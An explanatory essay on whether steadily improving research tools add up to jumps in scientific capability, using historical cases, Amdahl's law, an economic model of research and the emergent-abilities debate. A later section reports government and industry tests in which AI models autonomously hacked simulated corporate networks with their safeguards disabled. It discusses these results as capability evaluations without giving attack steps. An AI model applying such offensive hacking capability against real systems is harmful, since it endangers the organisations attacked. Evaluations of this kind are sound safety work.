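# Do better research tools add up to jumps in what science can do?

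## What counts as a tool, and what counts as a jump

Scientists' tools include microscopes, telescopes, computers, library catalogues, programs that check proofs and, more recently, AI systems that carry out parts of a research project by themselves. Most of these tools improve gradually. Each model is somewhat sharper, faster or cheaper than the one before, with no clear point at which it becomes a different thing. Engineers have asked since at least the 1960s whether such gains ever add up to a change in kind, so that a whole science moves much faster or takes up questions it could not study before. AI forecasters ask the same question today.

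The history of computing shows why it is not obvious that better tools add up to jumps in what science can do. At a scientific meeting in Denver in December 1961, Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, estimated that computers were already at least a million times faster than calculation by hand and a thousand times cheaper, according to Stuff Nobody Cares About's *In 1961 Dr. Richard W. Hamming Predicted The Harmful Effects*. Computers have since become faster by many more factors of ten. Most sciences have not sped up nearly as much, and neither have programmers. In *The Art of Doing Science and Engineering*, Hamming (1997) cited an estimate that programmers had become about 90 times more productive in thirty years, or 16 per cent a year. Hamming called this one person's guess, but a plausible one, and wrote that the gain was "like nothing at all" compared with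 the increase in computer speed.

But some questions did go from hopeless to routine. In 1949 the physicists Robert Richtmyer and Nicholas Metropolis hoped that computers would one day help with biological systems, which was far out of reach at the time. Twenty years later Michael Levitt and Arieh Warshel computed how the energy of a single protein varies with its shape (Day, 2015, *Modern computing in 1949*). Biochemists now run such calculations routinely. So a millionfold improvement in a tool can make a particular question answerable even if most of science continues at about its old pace.

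### Tools and research capability

A research tool is anything that performs or speeds up a step of research. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), the engineer Douglas Engelbart divided the means by which people extend their abilities into physical artifacts, language, methods and training. A microscope is an artifact. Fortran, an early programming language that let people write formulas much as they had learned them at school, is both a language and a piece of software. Hamming recalled that with Fortran he and his programmer produced almost ten times as much as other users for about the same effort. The microscope and Fortran both count as research tools, but training does not. Tools are of little use without training, so Engelbart studied the trained person, artifacts, language and methods as a single unit.

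Research capability is what a research community can find out in a given time with given people and money. *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (Engelbart, 1963) counts both quicker and better comprehension as gains in capability, and this definition includes both. It holds people and money fixed because a field that doubles its findings by doubling its staff has grown without becoming more capable.

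People easily mistake a tool's performance for the capability of its users. Hamming did so for years while he doubled the number of computations at Bell Laboratories every 15 to 20 months. The head of the mathematics department kept telling him that he could not go on at that rate forever. Remarks by the same department head eventually persuaded Hamming to stop counting operations and count how many "micro-Nobel prizes", his joke unit, he computed. If some other step is a bottleneck, limiting the whole however fast the rest becomes, operations can multiply for decades while the number of micro-Nobels hardly rises.

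### Four meanings of a jump

People who credit a tool with a "qualitative jump" may have any of four things in mind.

A level jump is a one-off leap far above a measure's past trend. AI Impacts, a research group that looks to past technologies for clues about AI, sizes such leaps in years of earlier progress. Suppose that a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and that a new device now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five years have really passed, so the jump is 95 years. If the measure had been growing exponentially, by a fraction g each year, the same reckoning needs logarithms:

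jump in years = ln(new value ÷ old value) ÷ ln(1 + g) − years elapsed

The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, a survey of past technologies for AI Impacts, estimated that it was around 400 years ahead of the trend. Yet its owners never filled the holds, and some forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship. The 400-year estimate also assumes linear or exponential growth, but British warships, which Grace used as a stand-in for ships in general, had been growing along an accelerating curve. Extending that curve reduces the lead to 11 or 13 years.

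A rate change is a lasting increase in the speed of progress, with or without a jump at the start. Printing is a fair example, because the press's clearer effect on book production was faster growth from then on. Production also rose sharply when the press arrived, but Grace found that rise not much larger than others in nearby centuries. The intensity of artificial light went from growing at about half a per cent a year to an average of 90 per cent a year for the next 65 years. Level jumps and rate changes often occur together and are easy to confuse, but the rate matters more over time. If one measure grows by 2 per cent a year and jumps tenfold once, a second measure that starts at the same level and switches from 2 to 20 per cent a year at the time of the jump overtakes it in about 14 years.

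A tool crosses a feasibility threshold when it becomes good enough to answer a question that nobody could answer before. The protein calculation of 1969 crossed one, and this required no leap in computers or change in their rate of improvement, because anything that rises at a steady rate eventually passes any fixed level. Crossing a threshold does not guarantee that research changes. Wagen (2023), in *Book Review*, quotes Hamming's confession about the fast Fourier transform, a quick way to split a signal into its component frequencies. The statistician John Tukey suggested the basic idea when Hamming had only a card-programmed calculator, on which the method was completely impractical. Some years later, when Hamming had a better machine, Tukey brought it up again. Hamming remembered it as one of Tukey's few bad ideas, forgot that it had been bad only because of the old equipment, and did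 not pursue it.

The remaining meaning of a jump is a change in who does the research, which can be tracked by the automation share, the fraction of research tasks that machines perform. In 1961 Bell Laboratories ran about a tenth of its experiments on computers instead of in a laboratory, and Hamming expected the proportion to reach nine tenths. Such a shift would greatly change how everyone there works, but not necessarily what they find out. If a simulated experiment takes as long as a physical one, costs as much and answers the same question, research capability does not change. Capability can also grow without automation, as when a new telescope lets astronomers study a class of distant objects they could not study before, while they still do all the same tasks themselves.

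### Sudden and fast

A measure can rise fast without rising suddenly, because a rise is sudden only if it departs from the measure's own past trend. Something that doubles every 18 months grows about a hundredfold in ten years and a millionfold in thirty. AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years ahead of the past trend it falls, so every point on that curve is a jump of zero years. Over the decades in which chess programs went from losing to amateurs to beating the world champion, their playing strength rose so smoothly that Grace noticed a point in 2008 that was four years ahead of trend.

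A change can also be sudden compared with the earlier trend without being fast in absolute terms. If a measure has been rising by 0.1 per cent a year and then rises by 2 per cent in a single year, the formula gives a jump of about 19 years, though few users would notice the difference.

Much of the talk about sudden breakthroughs probably comes from people who check on fast-improving tools only occasionally. A researcher who finds a tool useless and tries it again ten years later may find it a hundred times better. That researcher sees a jump, though a plot of the tool's performance every year would show a smooth curve.

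### The telegraph of 1858

Before the transatlantic telegraph, news from New York went to London by ship, which took more than a week even on the fastest crossings. In 1858 a telegraph cable across the Atlantic worked for about a month before it failed. Its operators sent a 98-word message in 16 hours, or just under ten minutes a word. For a short message this was an enormous level jump. But a ship carries a long letter as quickly as a short one, and Grace calculated that the ship was still faster for messages over about 1,400 words, if the sender had already written them down.

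At a fixed transmission rate, the cable's advantage over a ship shrinks in proportion to the length of the message. The cable was a hundred times faster for 14 words, fourteen times faster for the 98-word message, and no faster for 1,400 words. A 14,000-word report would have arrived about ten times sooner by sea. The cable was therefore a large change for a merchant who wanted a price from London, but not for an editor who wanted the full text of a long speech. Grace and colleagues also found a fairly smooth trend in the total capacity of the cables under the Atlantic.

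Almost every technology allows the same freedom in choosing a measure. For the cotton gin, a machine that takes the seeds out of cotton, AI Impacts lists eight possible measures, including the amount ginned per minute under perfect laboratory conditions, the amount per worker per day, the cost, and the number of injured workers. A new gin might produce a jump in one of these and no change in the rest. With enough ingenuity, anyone can construct a measure that contains a jump. AI Impacts gives the example of weekly seltzer deliveries from one grocery to Grace's street, which jumped around the time Grace's household discovered that the grocery's seltzer was the cheapest.

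For research, one could measure calculations per second, papers per year, the cost of an experiment, or the time it takes to answer a given question. Time to an answer is the closest measure of research capability, but it is also the hardest to plot because researchers seldom answer the same question twice. Most arguments about jumps therefore rely on the tool's performance, which is easier to measure but, as Hamming's department head saw, less interesting.

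### When more becomes different

Anderson (1972) argued in *More Is Different* that quantity can turn into quality in physics, because large collections of particles show entirely new properties, such as superconductivity, that nobody can simply extrapolate from the behaviour of a few particles. But Anderson was writing about matter, and his argument gives no reason to expect that ten times as much computing will also produce something entirely new.

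Engelbart wanted to know how a better means of writing and arranging symbols would change the way people think. He found it simpler to test a worse one, so he tied a pencil to a brick. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, he reported that writing one short sentence took 7 seconds on a typewriter, 20 seconds in ordinary handwriting and 65 seconds with the brick. Writing larger cut the brick time to 42 seconds but used more paper. He thought that if nobody had ever had a handier pencil, commerce and government would have kept their records in some other form. The labour of doing sums and setting out long arguments would also have discouraged people from experimenting with new concepts, and some of them from doing intellectual work at all.

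Engelbart timed how long it took to write a sentence with different tools, but he only imagined how such differences would affect a civilisation. One sentence written by an untrained hand cannot establish much about the history of government, and he claimed only "a little intuitive substantiation" for his view. Still, the differences he measured are small. Tying a brick to the pencil slowed handwriting by a factor of a little over three, and typing was nine times as fast as writing with the brick. If Engelbart was even roughly right about the consequences, they do not require a millionfold change.

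Engelbart's account of the mechanism is more persuasive than the experiment. People build complicated skills out of simpler ones, so an improvement in a simple skill can spread to the skills that depend on it. He described an imaginary typewriter, much like a word processor, with a stylus that copied any line of text the writer swept it across. Besides saving some retyping, it would let a writer rearrange old drafts quickly. The writer could then put thoughts down in any order, keep more complicated lines of argument going, and maintain files that feed into the work at hand. Each of these habits makes further ones practical. Engelbart thought that such equipment would normally reach the market slowly and that people would change their ways a little at a time, so none of this had to be sudden.

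In the passage that Wagen quotes, Hamming argues that a tenfold change "produces fundamentally new effects". He adds that people who always react to new things with "it's nothing new" keep themselves from contributing to them. He had made the same point in Denver in 1961, when he also said that scientists had only gradually realised the computer's potential for new effects.

How sudden a tenfold gain is depends on how fast the field normally improves. In a field whose measure grows by 2 per cent a year, gaining a factor of ten all at once is a level jump of about 116 years. For computers that double in speed every 18 months, it is five years of ordinary progress. By Hamming's rule, computing should therefore produce fundamentally new effects about twice a decade without ever leaving its trend. The rule is about feasibility thresholds and gives no reason to expect a break in the curve.

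The factor of ten isn't special either. Hamming gave no derivation for it, and his own stories suggest other numbers. When Bell Laboratories attached a small, cheap computer to the cyclotron (a particle accelerator) at Brookhaven, he judged that it at least doubled the machine's effective productivity. The computer displayed data during a run, so the physicists could stop if, for example, they saw that the specimen was off centre. Bell Laboratories then put small computers into other laboratories, at first to collect and display data and soon to run the experiments, which greatly widened the range of possible experiments. In this case, a twofold gain began a different way of working. On the other hand, Hamming doubted that hundreds more simulated trajectories would have taught him as much about the Nike guided missile as the few he could compute on slow equipment and had to think about carefully.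 The size of the gain needed depends on how far the tool fell short of the task and whether the tool was what held the work back.

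## How gradual improvement can cross a threshold

The *Great Eastern* and the Atlantic telegraph both come from an AI Impacts survey that gives a rough idea of how often technologies depart from their past trends. Over several years, the researchers collected about ninety suggestions of changes that might have been abrupt. These came from answers to questions on Facebook and Quora, responses to a bounty, and Google image searches for graphs with sudden bends. The researchers then looked for historical data and ended up with 37 trends, or 38 by a later count.

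The group measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate, which they calculated as the average between the last data point before the jump and some earlier one. When a trend seemed to have sped up, they waited for a third point before using the faster rate. They called a jump robust if a researcher judged it a clear break with an established trend.

Grace reported ten events that caused robust jumps of more than a century and five that caused robust jumps of ten to a hundred years. Another 48 events caused jumps of ten years or more, but the past trends were so unclear that these jumps weren't remarkable. On average, the large robust jumps accounted for 14 per cent of a trend's total progress.

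That share is probably too high for technology in general, since people had suggested many of the cases because they looked abrupt. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) offers its figures only as a loose upper bound for similar trends. Many of the past trends are also guesses. Two obscure cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, each appear to be over a thousand years ahead of the earlier trend, but the researchers knew so little about earlier gins that the jumps could easily reflect gaps in the record. Grace also relied on personal judgement to separate robust jumps from unclear ones. Grace would not have been surprised if further checking had added or removed one or two robust events, but would have been surprised by a change of more than three.

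In the survey, jumps were much more common in the features of products, such as the size of a ship, than in other measures. The 16 product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, and the other 22 measures averaged 0.7. If this holds for research, jumps should be easier to find in a tool's specifications than in what scientists learn with it. Jumps also tended to coincide with sharp changes in the rate of progress. Of the 15 trends with such a change, 14 had a jump at the time of one, though Grace called this a quick observation that needs checking. In 1987, for example, a new ceramic raised the highest temperature at which any known material conducts electricity without resistance by 140 years' worth of progress. The record had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, and afterward it rose by 5.7 degrees a year.

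### The flight of 1919

Four of the ten large jumps were in the speed of crossing the Atlantic. Passenger liners had been getting slightly faster for about eighty years when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in 1919. They took around 16 hours, at about four times the liners' record speed. AI Impacts puts their flight 351 years ahead of the trend.

Aeroplanes had not suddenly become faster. In the same group's series of airspeed records from 1903 to 1976, the only jump of more than ten years' progress came in 1956. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record liner of 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But the first aeroplanes flew a few hundred feet, and a nonstop crossing is about 1,600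 miles.

So two quantities were rising steadily, and one of them could not count until the other was high enough:

- while aircraft range is below 1,600 miles, record speed = ship speed
- once range reaches 1,600 miles, record speed = the higher of ship speed and aircraft speed

The jump is the gap between aircraft speed and ship speed on the day aircraft range reaches 1,600 miles. Aircraft speed was growing faster than ship speed, so the gap widened every year. The First World War probably widened it further, because the *Daily Mail* suspended its large prize for the crossing during the war while aircraft went on improving.

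A few weeks before Alcock and Brown's flight in 1919, another crew flew across the Atlantic in several hops. The longest hop covered more than half the ocean in about 15 hours, but the whole journey took more than ten days, longer than a good liner would have taken. The plane was already fast enough to beat a liner and lacked only the range to cross without stopping.

The same thing can happen with any research tool that needs a minimum of one quality before another is useful. Imagine a simulation that gets faster every year but is too inaccurate to trust. The extra speed doesn't help the laboratory until the simulation is accurate enough, and then the laboratory benefits from many years of speed improvements at once. People could see this jump coming by tracking the simulation's speed and accuracy separately, if they knew how much accuracy the work required, but not by tracking the laboratory's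 output alone.

### Missiles and chain reactions

Forecasters had an even better chance of foreseeing the intercontinental ballistic missile. The Soviet R-7, first tested successfully in August 1957, cut the minimum time to send a weapon between Moscow and New York from around 14 hours to around 24 minutes, about 500 years ahead of the trend.

An aeroplane can be slow and still fly a long way. A ballistic missile can't, because it coasts without power for most of its flight, like a thrown stone, and its speed at the start determines how far it goes. Ignoring air and the curvature of the Earth, the greatest distance it can cover is

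range = v² ÷ g

where v is the launch speed and g is the acceleration of gravity. Crossing 1,600 miles takes a launch speed of about 5 kilometres a second. The missile climbs at 45 degrees, so its speed over the ground is about 3.6 kilometres a second, or 7,000 knots, the figure that Grace gives. The fastest earlier aircraft in AI Impacts' table for this crossing, the Lockheed Constellation of 1945, flew at 288 knots. The first missile to cross the Atlantic at all therefore had to beat that by a factor of more than twenty.

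Grace argues that people watching the trends could have predicted this jump. Rockets were gaining speed faster than aeroplanes, and people could calculate the speed a rocket needed for intercontinental range. They could have worked out the size of the jump from the physics and its rough date from the trend in rocket speeds.

Nuclear weapons were much harder to foresee. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. One of the first nuclear weapons, in 1945, was about 4,500 times as powerful, a jump equal to some 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. These weapons work by a chain reaction, in which each atom that splits releases neutrons that split others. If each split causes k more on average, the nth generation contains kⁿ splits for each one at the start. When k is 0.9, the reaction dies out after a total of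 about ten splits. When k is 1.1, it grows almost 14,000-fold in a hundred generations. The value of k depends on how much material there is and how closely it is packed, so adding a little more material has hardly any effect until k passes 1, when the effect becomes enormous.

Nobody could have found this threshold by studying gunpowder and TNT, which release chemical energy. Physicists did not discover that uranium atoms split until the end of 1938, less than seven years before the first bomb. The threshold is only part of the explanation. The United States spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars on the project, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. Nuclear weapons were also not clearly cheaper than earlier explosives as a way to cause an explosion.

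Forecasters can predict this kind of jump if they know where the threshold is and can measure progress towards it. Rocket engineers could do both in the early 1950s, unlike explosives experts in 1930, who could do neither.

### Tasks with many steps

Long tasks have a softer threshold. Suppose a task has n steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and a single mistake makes the whole task fail. The chance of finishing is then pⁿ. For a task of 100 steps, raising p from 99 to 99.9 per cent raises the chance of finishing from 37 to 90 per cent.

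| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

This gain of less than one percentage point per step removes nine errors in ten. If the error rate per step in the 100-step task starts at 10 per cent and halves repeatedly, the chance of finishing rises from 0.003 per cent to 0.6, 8, 28, 53 and then 73 per cent. Someone who tries the tool twenty times at each stage will most likely see no successes at the first two stages, one or two at the third and ten or eleven at the fifth. Each halving is the same proportional improvement, but a test that records only success or failure misses the early ones.

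Even when a task chains many steps together, its success rate rises quickly only if the error rate per step falls quickly. For any long task, going from 10 to 90 per cent success takes about a 22-fold cut in the error rate. If errors halve once a year, that takes four and a half years, and people who test the tool every few months will see a fairly gradual rise.

The formula also underestimates success on most real work, because people and programs correct some of their mistakes. A tool that errs on 1 per cent of steps but repairs nine in ten of those errors is as reliable as one that errs on 0.1 per cent. A tool that learns to check its own work can therefore go from 37 to 90 per cent success on the 100-step task, even if it makes as many mistakes at first as it did before.

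### The dispute over emergent abilities

AI researchers argued over this arithmetic in the early 2020s while trying to predict what larger language models would be able to do. Language models are the programs behind chatbots, and they are trained on huge amounts of text. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In one example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems until they reached about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), at which point scores rose sharply.

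Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo answered in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They pointed out that a sum counts as correct only if every digit is right, so the chance of a correct answer again follows the formula pⁿ. When they scored GPT-3 models by how far each answer was from the correct one, the sharp bend in the curve became a smooth slope. When they tested the smaller models on many more sums, those models did get some right, and more often than by chance. In a large collection of language tasks called BIG-Bench, over 92 per cent of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for a near miss. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough score.

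Wei and colleagues had raised this possibility themselves, but thought it was an incomplete explanation at best. Wei later added that the strict score is the one people care about in arithmetic, since a nearly correct sum is still wrong.

Later studies partly supported each side. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023), Shengding Hu and colleagues had small models attempt each task repeatedly until they succeeded, which let them measure success rates far too low for an ordinary test to detect. Before training a larger model, they used these rates to predict its score at writing code almost exactly. But in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found tasks on which models did no better than guessing until their general skill at predicting text passed a certain level. This threshold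 remained even when the scoring gave partial credit.

Schaeffer and colleagues were right that a sharp bend in a pass-or-fail score is weak evidence of a sharp change inside the model. The change in usefulness is still real. An engineer who needs correct sums can use a program that gets 99.99 per cent of the digits right, but not one that gets 90 per cent right. A feasibility threshold concerns what people can do with a tool, so the pass-or-fail score is the right one for deciding whether the tool has crossed it. A smoother score, such as the share of digits that are correct, is more useful beforehand, for judging how far away the threshold is.

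### FrontierMath Tier 4

Tier 4 is the hardest set of problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics test run by the research group Epoch AI. The best score was about 5 per cent when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98. Epoch AI revised the problems in between, so the two scores are not exactly comparable, but no revision could account for most of the difference.

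Even allowing for all-or-nothing marking, this rise suggests that the models' underlying ability improved extremely fast. If each problem were a chain of the same number of independent steps, going from 5 to 97.6 per cent would require the error rate per step to fall by a factor of about 120, or halve about seven times in 14 months. If the problems varied in length, the fall would have to be even larger. This calculation simplifies real mathematics, where steps are not identical and a model may fail for lack of an idea rather than through a slip.

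The scores rose very steeply over several models, though the first and last alone would suggest a single leap. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5 Pro, solved six of the 48 problems then in the set, or 13 per cent. In the revised scores that Vellum reproduces from OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic's Opus 5 has 73.2 per cent and Fable 5 has 87.8 per cent. These revised scores all correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 41. If the set has 41 problems, GPT-6 Astra solved four more than Fable 5.

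A finer measure would have given some warning. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 Pro on the whole set twice. It solved six problems in each run and eight altogether, so it solved four in both runs and four in only one. A model that solves a problem in one of two attempts is near the threshold for that problem, and a modest improvement should let it solve the problem reliably. Counting the problems a model solves at least once over many runs shows how many are in this position.

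The other forty problems are less informative. The test checks only the final answer, so a model that slipped on the last line gets the same mark as one that had no idea how to begin. Because these problems made up 83 per cent of the set, even a careful observer in 2025 would have had trouble guessing whether models would take one year or ten to solve them.

### The Zero Energy network

The change on the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network looks much more abrupt. The institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, spent five months building Zero Energy, the computer network of an imaginary company, for models to break into. It had planted a weak route into its earlier networks, but not into this one. According to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt, while its successors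 GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded without human help in every run they completed (11 and 12 runs, respectively).

The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and nobody was defending the network. A configuration error also gave the models more access at the start than the institute intended. These conditions limit what we can infer about real companies from the result, but they don't explain why one model always failed and two always succeeded.

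AI Impacts would not have counted this as a jump, because its method requires at least two earlier points to establish a trend and Zero Energy was new. Small numbers of runs also exaggerate the contrast. A model with a 78 per cent chance of success on each run will succeed twelve times out of twelve about one time in twenty, and a model with a 20 per cent chance will fail all twelve about one time in fourteen. A change from no successes to twelve out of twelve might therefore reflect a rise in the chance of success from 20 to 78 per cent.

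Even so, chained steps alone probably don't account for it. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports that the average success rate on long attack scenarios rose from 27 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 59 per cent with GPT-6 Astra. If those scenarios were simple chains, the error rate per step fell by a factor of about two and a half. If the same fall applied to Zero Energy, and GPT-6 Astra had an 80 per cent chance of breaking in, GPT-5.6 Sol should have succeeded more than half the time. This is a rough check, because the scenarios surely differed in length and difficulty, but the gap between that prediction and the actual result is wide.

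One possible explanation is a limit on time or computing. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the older model might have broken into the network with more time, more text to work with or different instructions. A model that needs even slightly more than the limit allows fails every time.

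The newer models may also have worked differently. They formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, behavior the institute had not seen before in its simulated networks. If the older model couldn't do this at all, it would have failed on a network without a planted route, however reliable its individual steps were.

On an earlier network, a finer measure did show progress before any model succeeded. The AI Security Institute had divided The Last Ones, a simulated attack with a planted route, into 32 steps. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 never finished, but it completed 16 steps on average, so models were already halfway before the first complete success. The institute found that Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and finished in 3 out of 10 attempts. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 out of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack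 In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

For Zero Energy, the available signs were mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the older model solved 7 of 11 long scenarios at least once, which suggests it was not far from solving harder ones. But it solved only 19 of 197 challenges involving real software and hardware, and Irregular noted clear limitations against well-defended targets. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the institute repeatedly underestimated how fast hacking ability was growing. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said it had expected Zero Energy to last a lot longer.

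The institute could not have counted steps on Zero Energy as it had on The Last Ones, because Zero Energy had no planted route and so no list of steps. Once a model has found a way in, testers can list the steps on that route and measure how far weaker models get, but that is too late to warn them of the first model's success.

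## Why a much faster tool often changes little

A tool can cross a feasibility threshold and go on improving for years while the research around it hardly speeds up. The usual explanation comes from computer engineering. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that adding processors to a machine would help less than people hoped, because some parts of a program have to run one after another. Engineers call his rule Amdahl's law, and it holds for any job made up of successive steps:

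speed-up of the whole job = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)

Here p is the fraction of the original time that one step took, and s is how many times faster that step has become.

Suppose a study takes twelve months, four of them for calculation. A computer twice as fast shortens the study to ten months, one ten times as fast to 8.4 months, and one a hundred times as fast to just over eight. The first doubling saves two months, and all later improvements together can save only two more. However fast the computer becomes, the study still takes at least eight months, so it can never be more than one and a half times as fast.

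In many fields, the step that a tool speeds up takes only a small part of a project's time. Blekhman supposes in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5 per cent of a biomedical project's time. An AI system that did both a hundred times faster would shorten the project by less than 5 per cent. The scientists would still wait 12 to 18 months for a grant and many months to breed mice with the right genes.

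### Research as an average

Amdahl's law counts only time, but a laboratory that saves money on one step can also spend more on the others. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, built a model that allows for this. He divides the research in a field into a large number of equally important tasks, and treats the rate of progress as a kind of average of the output at each task:

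rate of progress = ζZ^φ × (average of r^θ over all tasks)^(1/θ)

- r is the output at one task. If people do the task, r is their productivity, H, times the amount of labour. If machines do it, r is the machines' productivity at that task, m, times the amount of machinery. Machines include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI.
- γ (gamma) is the automation share. It enters the formula through r, as does M, the average of m over the machine tasks.
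- θ (theta) is a negative number that sets how strongly the tasks hold each other up.
- Z is the level the field has reached, such as the density of transistors on a chip. φ (phi) sets whether further progress gets easier or harder as Z rises, and ζ (zeta) is a constant.

The argument depends mostly on θ, which determines what kind of average this is. Suppose a project has two tasks, each with an output of 1, and a new tool raises the output of one to 100.

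| θ | Kind of average | New average | Highest possible average as that output keeps rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic (ordinary) | 50.5 | No limit |
| 0 | Geometric | 10 | No limit |
| −1 | Harmonic | 1.98 | 2 |
| −∞ | Smallest value | 1 | 1 |

With the ordinary average, a good enough tool for one task can make up for poor output on all the others. If the exponent is zero or below, a single task with no output brings the average to zero, as in a chain of steps where one mistake ruins the result. If it is below zero, there is also a limit to how much any one tool can raise the average.

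Jones uses the harmonic mean, which is one divided by the average of the reciprocals, as the central case for two reasons. Amdahl's law is a harmonic mean of the speeds of a computer's parts, and Jones and a colleague estimated that θ is about −1 for the median field, which corresponds to a harmonic mean.

In his main example, Jones assumes that machines account for one third of research spending, because labour's share is about two thirds in American and OECD data. He also assumes, purely for illustration, that machines do half the tasks. These assumptions imply that machines do their tasks for a quarter of what people would cost.

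If the machines then become infinitely good at the tasks they already do, the field progresses only 2.25 times as fast, because two gains of 1.5 times multiply together. The first comes from removing the delay caused by machine tasks, which was a third of the total, as calculation was in the twelve-month study. The second comes from moving the third of the budget spent on machines to people, which buys 1.5 times as much human work. A field that cannot find more people to hire gets only the first gain.

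Even a 2.25-fold speedup is too high an estimate for AI alone, because much of the spending on machines and materials goes on telescopes, buildings and electricity. If AI performed half of the machine tasks and became infinitely good at them, progress would speed up by 44 per cent.

A small improvement in the machines speeds up progress by the size of the improvement times the machines' share of spending. Here that share is a third, so making the machines 1 per cent better speeds up progress by a third of 1 per cent. The share falls as the machines improve. Once they are a hundred times better, they take only about 5 per cent of the budget, and a further 10 per cent improvement speeds up progress by less than half a per cent.

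### When the human tasks run out

Machines can also take over tasks that people do now. Let ρ (rho) be the fraction of their present tasks that people keep, and λ (lambda) the number of times better the machines have become. With machines starting at a third of spending and half the tasks, and θ at −1, Jones's formula simplifies to

increase in the rate of progress = (3 ÷ (2ρ + (2 − ρ) ÷ √λ))²

| Share of their present tasks that people keep | Machines no better than now | Machines 100 times better | Machines infinitely good |
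|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 2.04 | 2.25 |
| Half | 1.44 | 6.8 | 9 |
| A tenth | 2.04 | 59 | 225 |
| None | 2.25 | 225 | No limit |

If people keep all their tasks, making the machines a hundred times better only doubles the rate of progress. Handing every task to machines of the present quality multiplies the rate by 2.25. Doing both multiplies it by 225, because once machines do every task, the whole process speeds up by as much as the machines improve. It cannot speed up by more than that, so machines of finite quality still limit the rate of progress.

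Steady automation can therefore look unimpressive for a long time. Suppose the machines are already a hundred times better and each year they take over another tenth of the tasks people had at the start, so that the automated share rises in a straight line. The multiple begins at 2.0 and in successive years reaches 2.5, 3.0, 3.8, 5.0, 6.8, 9.8, 15, 27, 59 and 225. The field speeds up a little more than threefold over the first five years and almost fourfold in the tenth year alone.

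Jones calls AI "transformative" if it raises the rate of progress tenfold. With θ at −1, machines cannot do this until they have taken over roughly half of people's tasks, however capable they are. If they take over 60 per cent, they must be about a hundred times better than now, and if they take over 80 per cent, only about ten times better. For a laboratory in this position, a machine that can do more kinds of work is usually worth more than one that does the same work extremely well.

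The leap from 59 to 225 depends on the assumption that machines are as good at the last human tasks as at all the others. That may well be wrong, because the tasks people keep longest are presumably the ones machines do worst. In Jones's model, a laboratory starts using a machine for a task as soon as it costs no more than a person. If machines take over the last tenth of tasks at the same cost as people, progress does not speed up and the multiple stays at 59. The multiple reaches about 107 when machines do those tasks at a quarter of the human cost, and it keeps rising as they improve. So the final rise will be sudden only if machines go quickly from matching people at the last tasks to far surpassing them.

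### The evidence for strong bottlenecks

Jones suggests checking θ by finding an important research task that some tool now does vastly better than before, and seeing whether progress in the field has exploded. One of his examples is regression analysis, which economists use to estimate how one quantity, such as wages, varies with others, such as schooling. Solving the equations for a single regression on a very large data set would take him a lifetime by hand, but his computer does it in a minute. A working life contains about five million minutes, so the computer is about five million times faster, but economists have not come to understand the economy five million times faster. Jones makes the same argument about AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, and the economist Bronwyn Hall made a similar one about computers in particle physics.

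The regression example overstates the gain, because economists ran smaller regressions or did without rather than spend a lifetime on one. The example also rules out less than it seems to. With the ordinary average, a five-million-fold gain at 1 per cent of the tasks would speed up a field some 50,000 times, which certainly did not happen in economics. But with the geometric mean, the same gain at a tenth of the tasks would speed it up less than fivefold, and nobody measures progress in economics well enough to rule that out.

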